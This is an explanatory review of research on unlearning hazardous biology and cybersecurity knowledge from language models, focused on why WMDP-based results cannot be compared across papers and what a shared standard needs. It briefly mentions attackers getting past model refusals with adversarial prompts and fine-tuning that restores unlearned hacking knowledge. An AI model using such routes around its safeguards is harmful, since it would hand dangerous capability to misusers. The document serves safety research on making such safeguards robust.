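# Why results on removing hazardous knowledge from language models cannot be compared, and what a shared standard would need

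## What is an unlearning result made of?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps its other abilities. A large language model stores what it has learned in billions of numerical parameters, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can find a fact among them and delete it like a row in a database. Researchers instead train the model a little further, with an objective that damages the unwanted knowledge and protects everything else. Then they test it twice, on what it should have lost and on what it should have kept. A typical paper reports those two scores and compares them with other methods' scores.

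Unlearning research grew out of privacy law. European Union data-protection rules let people ask a company to erase their data, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes early work on removing single training examples from a model. Researchers turned to hazardous knowledge later. Text from the internet includes material on making viruses more transmissible, synthesising toxic chemicals and breaking into computer systems, and models trained on that text learn some of this material.

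Developers usually guard against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, note that attackers get past refusals with adversarial prompts, and argue that even then they would get little from a model without the hazardous knowledge. Developers can instead filter hazardous material out of the training text, but only before training, so those who build on someone else's model have no control over it. *ConceptGuard* (2026) adds that filtering out a dual-use topic, one with both harmful and beneficial applications, removes the beneficial ones too. Unlearning has a similar problem. Li and colleagues accept that it may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggest giving vetted virologists and security professionals the original model.

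Researchers disagree on whether unlearning actually removes hazardous knowledge. *ConceptGuard* treats unlearning as only a candidate solution, because current methods may obscure the knowledge instead of removing it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model may also rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it has kept.

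### Two corpora and two tests

An unlearning experiment uses four bodies of text, but papers often have only two names for them, "forget set" and "retain set". Researchers train the model on a forget corpus and a retain corpus, then measure the result with a forget test and a retain test. Li and colleagues used all four when they published WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish.

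| | Purpose | In the biology experiment of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forget corpus | Specifies, during unlearning, what the model should lose | Papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature |
| Retain corpus | Holds the rest of the model steady during unlearning | WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles |
| Forget test | Measures how much targeted knowledge is left | The biology questions of WMDP |
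| Retain test | Measures how much other ability is left | MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation |

Papers use "forget set" to mean different things. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define it as a set of test questions, which makes WMDP's forget set its multiple-choice questions, whereas Li and colleagues use "forget dataset" for the PubMed papers. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use "forget set" for part of the model's original training data. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses one name for both the text the model should forget and the text used to measure forgetting. "Accuracy on the forget set" can therefore mean a score on questions that the unlearning run trained against or a score on new questions, which is much harder to lower.

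*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, splits both sets into training and test parts and notes that earlier work often uses the whole sets. Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of their training because they wanted methods that generalise from samples to a whole field. Their forget corpus is still close to the test because it includes papers that the question writers had drawn on.

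When a method trains on data that is also in the retain test, its retain score can even rise above the original model's. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) compared seven methods, some of them on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. Two of the methods scored higher on the retain test than the original model did. Both fine-tune on answers in the retain corpus, which are also part of TOFU's retain test.

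### How the corpora enter the training

Most methods that unlearn by further training minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L stands for loss, the number that training minimizes. The forget term shrinks as the model gets worse at the forget corpus. The retain term grows when the model changes on the retain corpus or gets worse at it, so it discourages both. The weight α sets how strongly it does so.

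*Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) gives two of the simplest cases. In gradient ascent, the forget term is the log-probability that the model assigns to the forget corpus, so training makes this text less likely. There is no retain term. Gradient difference adds one, the negative log-probability of the retain corpus, which keeps that text likely. Shkabrii and colleagues put the weight on the forget term instead, so a larger weight means more forgetting in their paper but less in one that follows the formula above.

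RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, works on the inside of the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations. RMU keeps a frozen copy of the original model beside the copy it is changing, picks one layer, and draws a random direction u that stays fixed throughout. Its two terms are

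L_forget = average over forget-corpus tokens of ‖new activations − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-corpus tokens of ‖new activations − original activations‖²

The forget term pulls the activations for every hazardous token towards one arbitrary point, and the constant c sets how far away that point is. The retain term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. When there are two subjects to unlearn, it alternates between them.

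Li and colleagues attribute the effect to the size of the new activations, which later layers cannot process well. Shkabrii and colleagues split the forget term algebraically into two parts: the distance of the average activation from the target, and the spread of the activations around their average. Minimising the sum moves the activations towards the target and also collapses them towards a single point. Once the activations of all forget tokens are the same, later layers receive the same input for different questions and can no longer give different answers. This harms protected facts that lie close to targeted ones. In a test with 1,024 fictitious people, a model had to forget the occupations of 256 of them and keep their university majors. RMU brought accuracy on occupations close to guessing, but accuracy on majors fell from 99% to 19%. The method proposed by Shkabrii and colleagues,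 which does not require the collapse, kept accuracy on majors at 97%.

RMU's formulas contain no WMDP or MMLU questions and rely entirely on the forget corpus to define what is hazardous and the retain corpus to define what deserves protection. A researcher who changes either corpus therefore gets a different model under the same method name. Li and colleagues collected retain corpora on biology and computing but chose WikiText because RMU did better when the retain corpus was unlike the forget corpus and so did not reteach the unlearned material.

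Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions (guessing gives 25%), while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its scores on the virology and computer security sections of MMLU dropped steeply, which Li and colleagues attribute to the choice of WikiText. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) argues more generally that scores on a retain test whose subjects are far from the target can stay high even when the model loses safe knowledge close to the target.

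### One method, many results

Anyone using RMU has to choose α, c, the layer, the learning rate and the length of training. Each combination produces a pair of forget and retain scores. The pairs that one method reaches form its tradeoff curve, which runs from a nearly untouched model to a badly damaged one. The single setting that a paper reports is its operating point.

One result dominates another when it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. In the results that Li and colleagues give for Zephyr-7B, a lower WMDP biology score and a higher MMLU score are better. RMU (31.2 and 57.1) dominates the three older methods they ran: SCRUB (43.8 and 51.2), SSD (50.2 and 40.7) and LLMU (59.5 and 44.7). SCRUB dominates SSD and LLMU. Neither of those two dominates the other, because SSD has the better WMDP score and LLMU has the better MMLU score. Dominance also depends on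 the tests used. SCRUB no longer dominates SSD if WMDP's cybersecurity questions are used, because SSD scored 35.0 on them and SCRUB scored 39.3.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens out of training data removes as much unwanted ability as filtering whole documents, while removing less wanted ability. Unlearning papers call this a Pareto improvement, a term borrowed from economics for a change that makes one score better and the other no worse.

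An undominated result can still be a bad one. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) lists four undominated results for one small model on TOFU. At one extreme, the model leaks 99.88% of the targeted facts but predicts the retain corpus almost perfectly, with a perplexity of 1.24 (lower perplexity means better prediction). At the other, leakage falls to 38.13% but perplexity rises to 79.11. Neither model would be acceptable. The paper applies a perplexity limit of 10 as a practical guardrail, notes that this is not a universal cutoff, and also reports the results without it. Some such rule is needed to pick the operating point, because dominance alone cannot decide between undominated results.

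Whole curves are more informative than single points. If one curve lies beyond another everywhere, its method is better under those conditions. If the curves cross, which method is better depends on how much lost ability a developer will accept, and two papers that each report one point may rank the methods in opposite orders. Tracing curves takes a lot of computation. Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 settings, using roughly 2,000 hours on H100 processors, with the same model, data, optimiser and training budget for every method on a given benchmark. Those conditions matter because a curve depends on the data as well as the method. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) treats the choice of forget and retain text as enough on its own to move the curve outward.

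### The retrained reference model

A tradeoff curve doesn't show when unlearning is complete. In principle, the scores of a reference model retrained from scratch without the forget corpus provide that endpoint. Yoon and colleagues base their definition of unlearning on this kind of retraining. Let D be the original training data and F the part to forget. Training involves chance, so each dataset gives a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if its output has the same distribution as models trained on D without F, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for these two cases, and they class what WMDP measures as suppression of a capability. Researchers on hazardous knowledge use the word more broadly.

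A score on the forget test can be too low, and comparing it with the reference model's score shows when it is. A model that never saw a text may still answer some questions about it by inference, as Yoon and colleagues note, while a model that refuses every question scores lower and resembles the reference less. TOFU can provide a reference with little compute, because models learn about its invented authors in a short fine-tuning run that anyone can repeat with some authors left out. MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles and books, also provides one.

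There is normally no version of a large model that was trained without the hazardous knowledge. One training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, and Thaker and colleagues add that outside researchers often cannot get access to the training data. Even a developer with enough money would have to decide what counts as hazardous knowledge before listing what to leave out. Bogen and colleagues observe that a developer can leave out a particular paper on designing viruses, but that "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern spread over many documents.

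Two teams have come close to providing a reference model by training on filtered text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They built a list of key terms from WMDP's own biology forget corpus, and their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two of those terms, 8.42% of the main training set. They also trained a model with a weaker filter in the last stage of training, which gives a second candidate for the reference. At the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored documents for harmfulness with a classifier and trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered text. Moving the classifier's threshold gave them different tradeoffs between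 safety and usefulness, so the reference, which was supposed to be a fixed point, is also a curve.

Papers on WMDP mostly aim for 25% instead, the score of random guessing. This convention is probably strict. At the threshold Chen and colleagues selected, the filtered model still scored 30.8% on their WMDP questions, compared with 33.7% without filtering, although harmful text that the classifier missed may explain part of the remaining gap to 25%. On a different benchmark without a reference, *Unilogit* (2025) compares whole curves and acknowledges that it has no definite point for the best attainable result.

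### What has to match

A reader can credit a difference between two unlearning results to the methods only if everything else is the same. A mismatch in any item below can invalidate the comparison.

- The target, meaning what the model should lose. Removing instructions for weapons is a smaller job than removing the chemistry behind them.
- The forget corpus and the retain corpus, down to the documents and how much of each the training uses.
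- The forget test and the retain test, in the same versions. An average over all of MMLU and a score on its virology questions are different retain tests.
- The base model. RMU took Zephyr-7B down by 32.5 points on WMDP's biology questions and the larger Yi-34B by 44.6, yet both ended near 31%, because Yi-34B started higher.
- The code, for unlearning and for testing. Wording and format of a prompt can shift a model's score, which is why Li and colleagues ran their questions through a fixed version of a public evaluation program.
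- The tuning budget: how many settings each method got to try, including the older methods that serve as comparison.
- The stopping rule, which decides when training ends and which of the saved models goes into the paper. It might fix a number of steps, a forget score to reach or a floor for the retain score.
- The scoring formula. The drop from 33.7% to 30.8% that Chen and colleagues measured is 2.9 percentage points, or 9% of the original score. They report it as 33%, since they count only the part of the score above guessing.

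## How much do papers using the same benchmark differ?

Thaker and colleagues surveyed the 72 papers from 2024 in Awesome LLM Unlearning, a public reading list on unlearning, and found that 82% measure forgetting with one set of questions and retention with another. Almost half use at least one of five benchmarks, and TOFU and WMDP alone appear in 31%. Papers that use the five received over 80% of the citations. These shares are rough because they depend on which papers the list's curators noticed.

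The popular benchmarks require different kinds of forgetting. TOFU has 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, and the model must forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. A benchmark on the Harry Potter novels has 300 questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 5. The Training Data Extraction Challenge has 20,000 passages that are easy to extract from a model. Thaker and colleagues count PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to be harmless, among the five popular benchmarks, but in its place they describe RWKU, which has 13,131 questions and requires the model to forget 200 celebrities.

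Two WMDP scores can be hard to compare, even though both are percentages on what seems to be the same test. The WMDP questions test only forgetting, so each paper can choose its own forget corpus, retain corpus, model and stopping rule. The survey cites four papers that used no unlearning benchmark other than WMDP, although Li and colleagues had warned that this could give a false sense of safety.

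### The corpora that come with WMDP

Li and colleagues released forget and retain corpora for biology and cybersecurity. They did not unlearn chemistry, because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

The biology retain corpus contains a sample of PubMed papers from across general biology. It excludes everything in the forget corpus, including the question writers' sources, and anything that matches keywords for the hazardous topics.

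For cybersecurity, the team searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "binary exploitation", "firmware extraction" and "network tunneling". Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for how much usable detail about attacks it contained. The team put only passages rated 9 or higher in the forget corpus. They built the retain corpus by searching for ordinary computing topics such as databases and operating systems.

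The biology corpus is therefore closer to its test than the cybersecurity corpus is. *SHRED* (2026) roughly measures the difference by searching the forget corpus for words of seven or more characters from each question's correct answer. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions, but for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches are accidental, so the true coverage is probably lower. But the search also misses answers made up of short words, numbers or code, which are probably more common in the cybersecurity test.

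*SHRED* concludes that many questions depend on knowledge from outside the corpora, so a model could unlearn a corpus completely without falling to 25% on the test. Li and colleagues claimed less for the corpora than *SHRED* says they did, since they wanted text that approximates the subject of the test. Still, a method that removes exactly what is in the forget corpus will look worse on cybersecurity than a cruder method that also damages all related knowledge.

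Li and colleagues then used WikiText instead of either retain corpus, to avoid reteaching what the method had removed. In their first results for Zephyr-7B, the college biology score barely changed (65.3% to 64.6%), but virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below the score expected from guessing, and computer security fell from 63.0% to 50.0%. WikiText contains little that would separate ordinary virology from hazardous virology.

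From the start, WMDP has had two candidate retain corpora for each subject. Its creators used one in their own experiments, but they also published the one they did not use and encouraged other researchers to try it.

### The benchmark changed after its release

The first release of WMDP had 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. A revision cut the total by 12%, to 3,668.

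The unlearning method also changed. The first version of the paper introduced CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). CUT gave the original model two prompts, for example "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's. Li and colleagues interpreted the difference as a direction from expertise to ignorance, and trained the model to shift its activations for hazardous text in that direction. Further experiments showed that the direction didn't matter and that CUT worked because it made the activations larger. The revision replaced the computed direction with a random one and called the simpler method RMU.

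The scores for Zephyr-7B, in percent, moved between the two versions:

| | Biology, first version | Biology, revision | Cybersecurity, first version | Cybersecurity, revision | MMLU, first version | MMLU, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 65.5 | 63.7 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 58.5 | 58.1 |
| CUT, later RMU | 29.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 | 28.2 | 57.0 | 57.1 |
| SCRUB | 45.2 or 43.4 | 43.8 | 38.4 or 37.3 | 39.3 | 53.7 or 51.9 | 51.2 |
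| SSD | 55.2 | 50.2 | 34.0 | 35.0 | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 59.5 | 38.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 | 44.7 |

The unmodified model is the same in both versions, so its 1.8-point drop on biology must come from the questions or how they were asked. After unlearning, the two versions differ by 1.9 points on biology and 3.3 on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues report that RMU performs as well as CUT, which would mean the test caused most of this gap too. But the test and the method changed together, so their effects can't be separated using these scores.

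Both versions have the same title, and a citation may refer to either. A new method that brings Zephyr-7B to 30% on biology would look better than the published method if its inventors checked the revision, but worse if they checked the first version.

The first version contains two sets of scores for SCRUB. In the main results, SCRUB scores 7.09 on MT-Bench, the test of conversation, close to the unmodified model's 7.33. In the appendix's detailed results, and in the revision, it scores 1.43, near the bottom of the scale. SCRUB's accuracy also differs between the first version's two tables, so the rows probably come from different settings. Readers would reach opposite conclusions about whether SCRUB leaves a model able to converse, depending on which table they read.

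The two versions also differ on the data used in a robustness experiment. Li and colleagues unlearned cybersecurity from Mistral-7B, the model underlying Zephyr-7B, and then found that fine-tuning restored its performance. They fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity retain corpus according to the first version, but on the forget corpus according to the revision. The difference matters a lot because unlearning has failed much more badly if the model recovers hacking knowledge from ordinary programming text than if it relearns it from text about hacking.

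### How later papers set up the experiment

Some later papers stay close to the original design. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) and *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) both use the released biology articles as the forget corpus, WikiText as the retain corpus and Zephyr-7B as the model, and they describe their settings in nearly identical words. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) uses the same two corpora on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its own method also needs reasoning that a model generated from the forget corpus, and worked mathematics to keep general reasoning intact. *RA$^2$* (2026) unlearns biology and cybersecurity with WikiText as the retain corpus, and uses both Zephyr-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B.

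Other papers replace the forget corpus. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning with the released corpora was difficult, especially for biology and for methods other than RMU. It therefore used Gemini, Google's language model, to turn all four corpora into question-and-answer pairs. The forget data were the pairs from the forget corpora, and the retain data were half pairs from the retain corpora and half WikiText. The paper chose this mixture after trying several datasets and combinations to get the best tradeoff. The corpora were thus tuned, like the learning rate, which is an advantage that a method run on the released corpora did not have.

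*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) deliberately varies the forget corpus and keeps WikiText as the retain corpus throughout, so its results can show what the forget corpus contributes. It compares the released corpora with three substitutes: textbooks written by a language model, lists of facts that GPT-4o-mini generates from a keyword, and documents that GPT-4o-mini selects from two large text collections.

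The largest departure is to build the forget corpus from the test questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) starts from WMDP questions that Deeb and Roger had filtered to remove duplicates and questions that test skill more than knowledge. It also drops questions with answers such as "none of the above", which leaves 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions. A language model then writes short sentences that state the fact behind each question, and three per question go into the forget corpus. *RepSelect* (2026) uses the same procedure, also with 189 biology questions, so its biology forget corpus has only 567 sentences. It also reports that answers had to be shorter than 60 characters.

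The papers disagree about what the training data should contain. Li and colleagues kept the questions out of training so that methods would have to generalise. *RepSelect* argues that the forget corpus should contain only the essential harmful facts, since every harmless word adds to the side effects. Both positions are reasonable, but a low WMDP score means something different under each. In the original design, it means that forgetting spread from research papers to questions the method had not seen. When the training sentences are made from the test, it means that the model lost facts it was trained to lose. This second task is much easier, and the test is also much shorter than the 1,520 biology questions of the first release.

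Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, name the 3,668 test questions as their forget set. For gradient ascent and NPO (negative preference optimization), a method that treats the forget corpus as examples of what the model should not write, their retain corpus is Wikidata, a database of facts. For RMU, they downloaded finished models, including the Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had trained with WikiText, a collection of articles, as the retain corpus. Their results, all reported under the name WMDP, therefore compare methods that used different retain corpora.

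Papers that use the same corpora still differ in how much they train. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* trains RMU on 800 samples of 512 tokens, or about 410,000 tokens. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* trains it on 2,000 samples of the same length. The amount of training can also differ between methods within a paper. The *Invariance* paper trains NPO for 2,000 steps on chunks of 1,024 tokens, which is at least five times as much text as it uses for RMU, counting repeats. This difference may be fair, since RMU needs little training, but a reader cannot tell whether it is from the final scores.

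Researchers also differ in how they choose which model to report. For NPO, the *Invariance* paper searches over the learning rate and the weight on the retain term, and keeps the model whose performance stays closest to the original's. Alone, this rule would favour the model that changed least, so it only makes sense with some requirement on forgetting. The paper's search starts at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, whereas Pan and Wang start at 10⁻⁷.

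Li and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for LLMU: four learning rates, three training lengths and three weights on forgetting. They also changed LLMU to stop after a fixed number of steps instead of when the forget loss reaches a maximum, and they cut every sample to 200 characters. A low score for LLMU on WMDP therefore applies to this adapted version, which LLMU's inventors might have tuned differently.

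The tests also differ. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) unlearns only cybersecurity, while the *Invariance* paper and the two others that use the released articles unlearn biology. All four cite WMDP, but a cybersecurity score can't be compared directly with a biology score. Zephyr-7B starts near 44% on cybersecurity and near 64% on biology, so its cybersecurity score has less than half as far to fall before it reaches the level of random guessing.

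To measure how much other knowledge a model retains, papers usually report its score on the whole MMLU test. Thaker and colleagues, however, describe WMDP's retain set as four MMLU sections: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* uses a 40% subset of MMLU and puts five worked examples in each prompt, while Li and colleagues gave none.

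The table below lists these choices, and its last column gives settings that differ between papers. A dash means that the comparison leaves out that detail, not that the paper fails to report it.

| Paper | Forget corpus | Retain corpus | Models, amount of training, selection and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | PubMed papers for biology, GitHub passages for cybersecurity | WikiText | Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B; WMDP and MMLU without worked examples; MT-Bench |
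| *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* | Released biology articles | WikiText | Zephyr-7B; RMU on 800 samples; NPO for 2,000 steps, keeping the model closest to the original's performance |
| *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* | Released biology articles | WikiText | Zephyr-7B; same amounts and selection rule as the *Invariance* paper |
| *Reasoning Model Unlearning* | Released biology articles; its own method adds reasoning traces | WikiText; its own method adds worked mathematics | Reasoning models; RMU on 2,000 samples |
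| *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* | Questions and answers generated from the released forget corpora | Half questions and answers from the released retain corpora, half WikiText | All WMDP questions for the subject, without worked examples; 40% of MMLU, with five |
| *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* | Released corpora and three substitutes | WikiText | Mistral-7B among others; whole tradeoff curves; tests of mathematics and trivia besides MMLU |
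| *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* | Sentences generated from 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity test questions | — | Three sentences per question |
| *RepSelect* | Sentences generated from 189 biology test questions | — | Three sentences per question |
| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* | As in the original, cybersecurity only | As in the original | Zephyr-7B; WMDP cybersecurity questions and MMLU |
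| Pan and Wang | Named as the 3,668 test questions | Wikidata | Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B; grid search for gradient ascent and NPO; downloaded models for RMU |
| *RA$^2$* | Biology and cybersecurity corpora matched to WMDP | WikiText | Zephyr-7B, averaged over ten random seeds; Qwen3-8B |

Only the *Invariance* paper and *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* match in every column. Most differences in the table have a sensible reason, such as a newer model or a cleaner forget corpus. But a reader who compares WMDP scores from two rows will usually be comparing the effects of several changes at once.

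### Baselines copied from other papers

Many papers compare a new method with published scores for older methods instead of rerunning those methods. This is safe only if the new experiment would have produced the same scores. One check is whether the unmodified model scores the same in both papers.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUARD-IT, a method that works without changing the model's weights. While the model is running, GUARD-IT compares each question with clusters of text the model is meant to forget. If the question is similar enough to a cluster, it rotates the activations in one layer away from the forgotten content. Turani, Parraga and colleagues tested GUARD-IT on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Zephyr-7B and took the older methods' scores from Li and colleagues.

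The unmodified Zephyr-7B in their table scores 43.10 on cybersecurity and 58.90 on MMLU. In the revised WMDP paper, which supplied the copied scores, it scores 44.0 and 58.1. Setting each method beside its own starting point gives the following:

| | Cybersecurity before | Cybersecurity after | Fall | MMLU before | MMLU after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD-IT, in Turani and colleagues | 43.10 | 26.47 | 16.63 | 58.90 | 58.05 | 0.85 |
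| RMU, in the revision by Li and colleagues | 44.0 | 28.2 | 15.8 | 58.1 | 57.1 | 1.0 |

Turani and colleagues give RMU an MMLU score of 57.50, but the revision gives 57.1. On the scores they print, GUARD-IT is better than RMU by 1.73 points on cybersecurity and 0.55 on MMLU, and they report an improvement on both. When each method is measured from its own starting score, using 57.1 for RMU, GUARD-IT's lead shrinks to 0.83 points on cybersecurity and 0.15 on MMLU. With 57.50, RMU would have lost only 0.6 points on MMLU, less than GUARD-IT.

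The same table gives a cybersecurity score of 44.00 for a baseline that only prompts the model and 43.10 for the unmodified model. Prompting probably had no effect, and the apparent gain in hacking knowledge probably comes from the copied rows, since the unmodified model scored 44.0 in the revision.

A difference this small could also be due to chance. The cybersecurity test had 2,225 questions at its first release. With that many questions, a score near 27% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores can be larger. A lead of 1.73 points would therefore be weak evidence that one method is better, even if both had been evaluated with the same test.

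Subtracting the starting scores only partly solves the problem, because a change in the test can affect an unlearned model more than the original. Pan and Wang tested the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, putting the questions into a chat format with an instruction to answer with a single letter. The unmodified Zephyr-7B scored 44.04% on cybersecurity, almost exactly as in the revision, but the RMU model scored 31.05%, nearly three points higher than the published 28.2%.

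In a second experiment by Pan and Wang, with a slightly different instruction, the unmodified model scored 42.88% and the RMU model 31.56%, so one score fell and the other rose. The unmodified model can therefore match the published score while the unlearned model does not. The shift in the RMU model's score is also larger than GUARD-IT's lead over it. This shift would favour GUARD-IT if GUARD-IT's own score stayed the same in the chat format, but settling the comparison would require running both methods in the same test.

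*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* copies the unmodified and RMU scores from the published release. This gives RMU the right starting score, but the new method's scores come from a different run of the test. The paper measures forgetting as the share of the drop from the starting score of 44.0% to 25% that a method achieves, then combines this with MMLU accuracy. RMU gets a combined score of 0.677 and the best new variant gets 0.674. The printed figures fit a harmonic mean, an average that is closer to the lower of two values. If the starting score were the 43.1% that Turani and colleagues report, the same formula would give RMU 0.674 and most of the gap would vanish.

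The paper copies published scores to avoid over-tuning a competitor. Those scores reflect the settings that the method's inventors chose, so nobody can accuse the new paper of running a rival badly. This is a reason not to retune RMU, but it doesn't rule out testing the released model again, as Pan and Wang did. Computing time is a poor reason to copy scores for Zephyr-7B, since *RA$^2$* lists under ten minutes for an entire RMU run.

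## Do these differences change which method looks best?

A change in test conditions can shift every method's score by the same amount, so the scores no longer match those in other papers but the methods stay in the same order. A claim that one method beats another fails only if that order changes. To check whether it does, researchers have to run at least two methods, change one condition and hold the rest fixed. Many experiments change one condition for a single method, which shows how far its score can move but not whether another method's score would have moved with it.

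### The forget corpus

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* has the most useful test on hazardous knowledge. It compares RMU with RR (Representation Rerouting), which also works on a model's activations, and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Only the forget corpus changes, between the released WMDP corpus and three substitutes for it (textbooks, filtered documents and keyword facts). Cybersecurity has a fifth corpus, CTFTime, which another team had scraped from the web.

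For each combination of model, method and corpus, the paper searches a grid of settings, so no method has to use settings that suit a different corpus. It then combines forgetting and retention in one number:

U = −0.5 × S_f + 0.5 × S_r

S_f is the percentage change in WMDP accuracy. S_r is the average percentage change on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA. A higher U is better. Each figure below is an average over a method's three best settings, and the methods appear in order of rank.

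| | Released WMDP corpus | Textbooks | Filtered documents | Keyword facts | CTFTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, biology | RR 29.4, RMU 24.5, ELM 18.8 | RMU 22.4, RR 21.5, ELM 13.5 | RMU 21.0, ELM 14.9, RR 11.1 | RR 19.2, RMU 13.7, ELM 8.4 | — |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | RMU 28.4, RR 26.3, ELM 7.4 | RR 21.4, RMU 15.5, ELM 12.6 | RR 22.9, ELM 12.0, RMU 4.9 | ELM 8.0, RR 2.8, RMU 0.0 | — |
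| Mistral-7B, cybersecurity | RMU 19.7, ELM 13.9, RR 2.0 | RR 20.3, RMU 19.5, ELM 14.7 | RR 17.6, RMU 10.5, ELM 7.2 | RMU 22.1, RR 18.7, ELM 9.1 | RR 4.2, ELM 3.6, RMU −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | RR 22.9, RMU 18.1, ELM 13.5 | RR 22.6, RMU 17.3, ELM 9.8 | RR 15.7, ELM 0.5, RMU −6.9 | RR 18.2, ELM 12.5, RMU 4.1 | RR 9.1, ELM 6.0, RMU 4.4 |

The best method depends on the forget corpus in three of the four rows. For Llama-3-8B on biology, using keyword facts instead of the released corpus reverses the whole ranking. The exception is Llama-3-8B on cybersecurity, where RR ranks first with every corpus, though the order of RMU and ELM still changes.

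Some of these reversals come from corpora that nobody would choose. With keyword facts, RMU left Llama-3-8B at 71.2% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 71.0% before unlearning. ELM did better by lowering the score to 51.3%, but that is still a failure. A fairer test uses only the released corpus and the textbooks, since the paper presents the textbooks as a comparable replacement. The best method still changes in the same three rows, but two of the new leads are under one point, which is too small to trust when each figure comes from only three settings.

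The largest change is for Mistral-7B on cybersecurity, where RR trails RMU by 17.7 points with the released corpus but leads by 0.8 with the textbooks. Forgetting hardly differs, with WMDP accuracy ending at 26.0% with the released corpus and 23.9% with the textbooks. But accuracy on school mathematics falls from 50.2% to 3.7% with the released corpus, and only to 47.7% with the textbooks. MMLU accuracy is similar in the two cases (55.4% and 57.4%), so a paper that used MMLU as its only retain test would have missed most of the damage.

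Some changes to the corpus matter less. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* altered the biology forget corpus in three ways before unlearning Zephyr-7B with RMU and NPO. It hid a random share of the tokens, had the model paraphrase the text, or had a language model rewrite it with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text). Neither method's WMDP or MMLU score changed much, except that forgetting became noticeably worse once more than about 30% of the tokens were hidden.

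The paper's explanation is that most of the words that drive forgetting survive all three kinds of damage. This would also fit the results for the substitute corpora, which differ from the released corpus in content as well as wording. If the explanation is right, two papers need forget corpora with the same content for their results to be comparable, but small differences in cleaning or formatting should matter little.

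### The retain corpus and the retain test

Few experiments on WMDP change only the retain corpus. Neither of the two below reruns a rival method with the new corpus, so they provide evidence about how the corpus affects scores, but not about whether it changes how methods rank.

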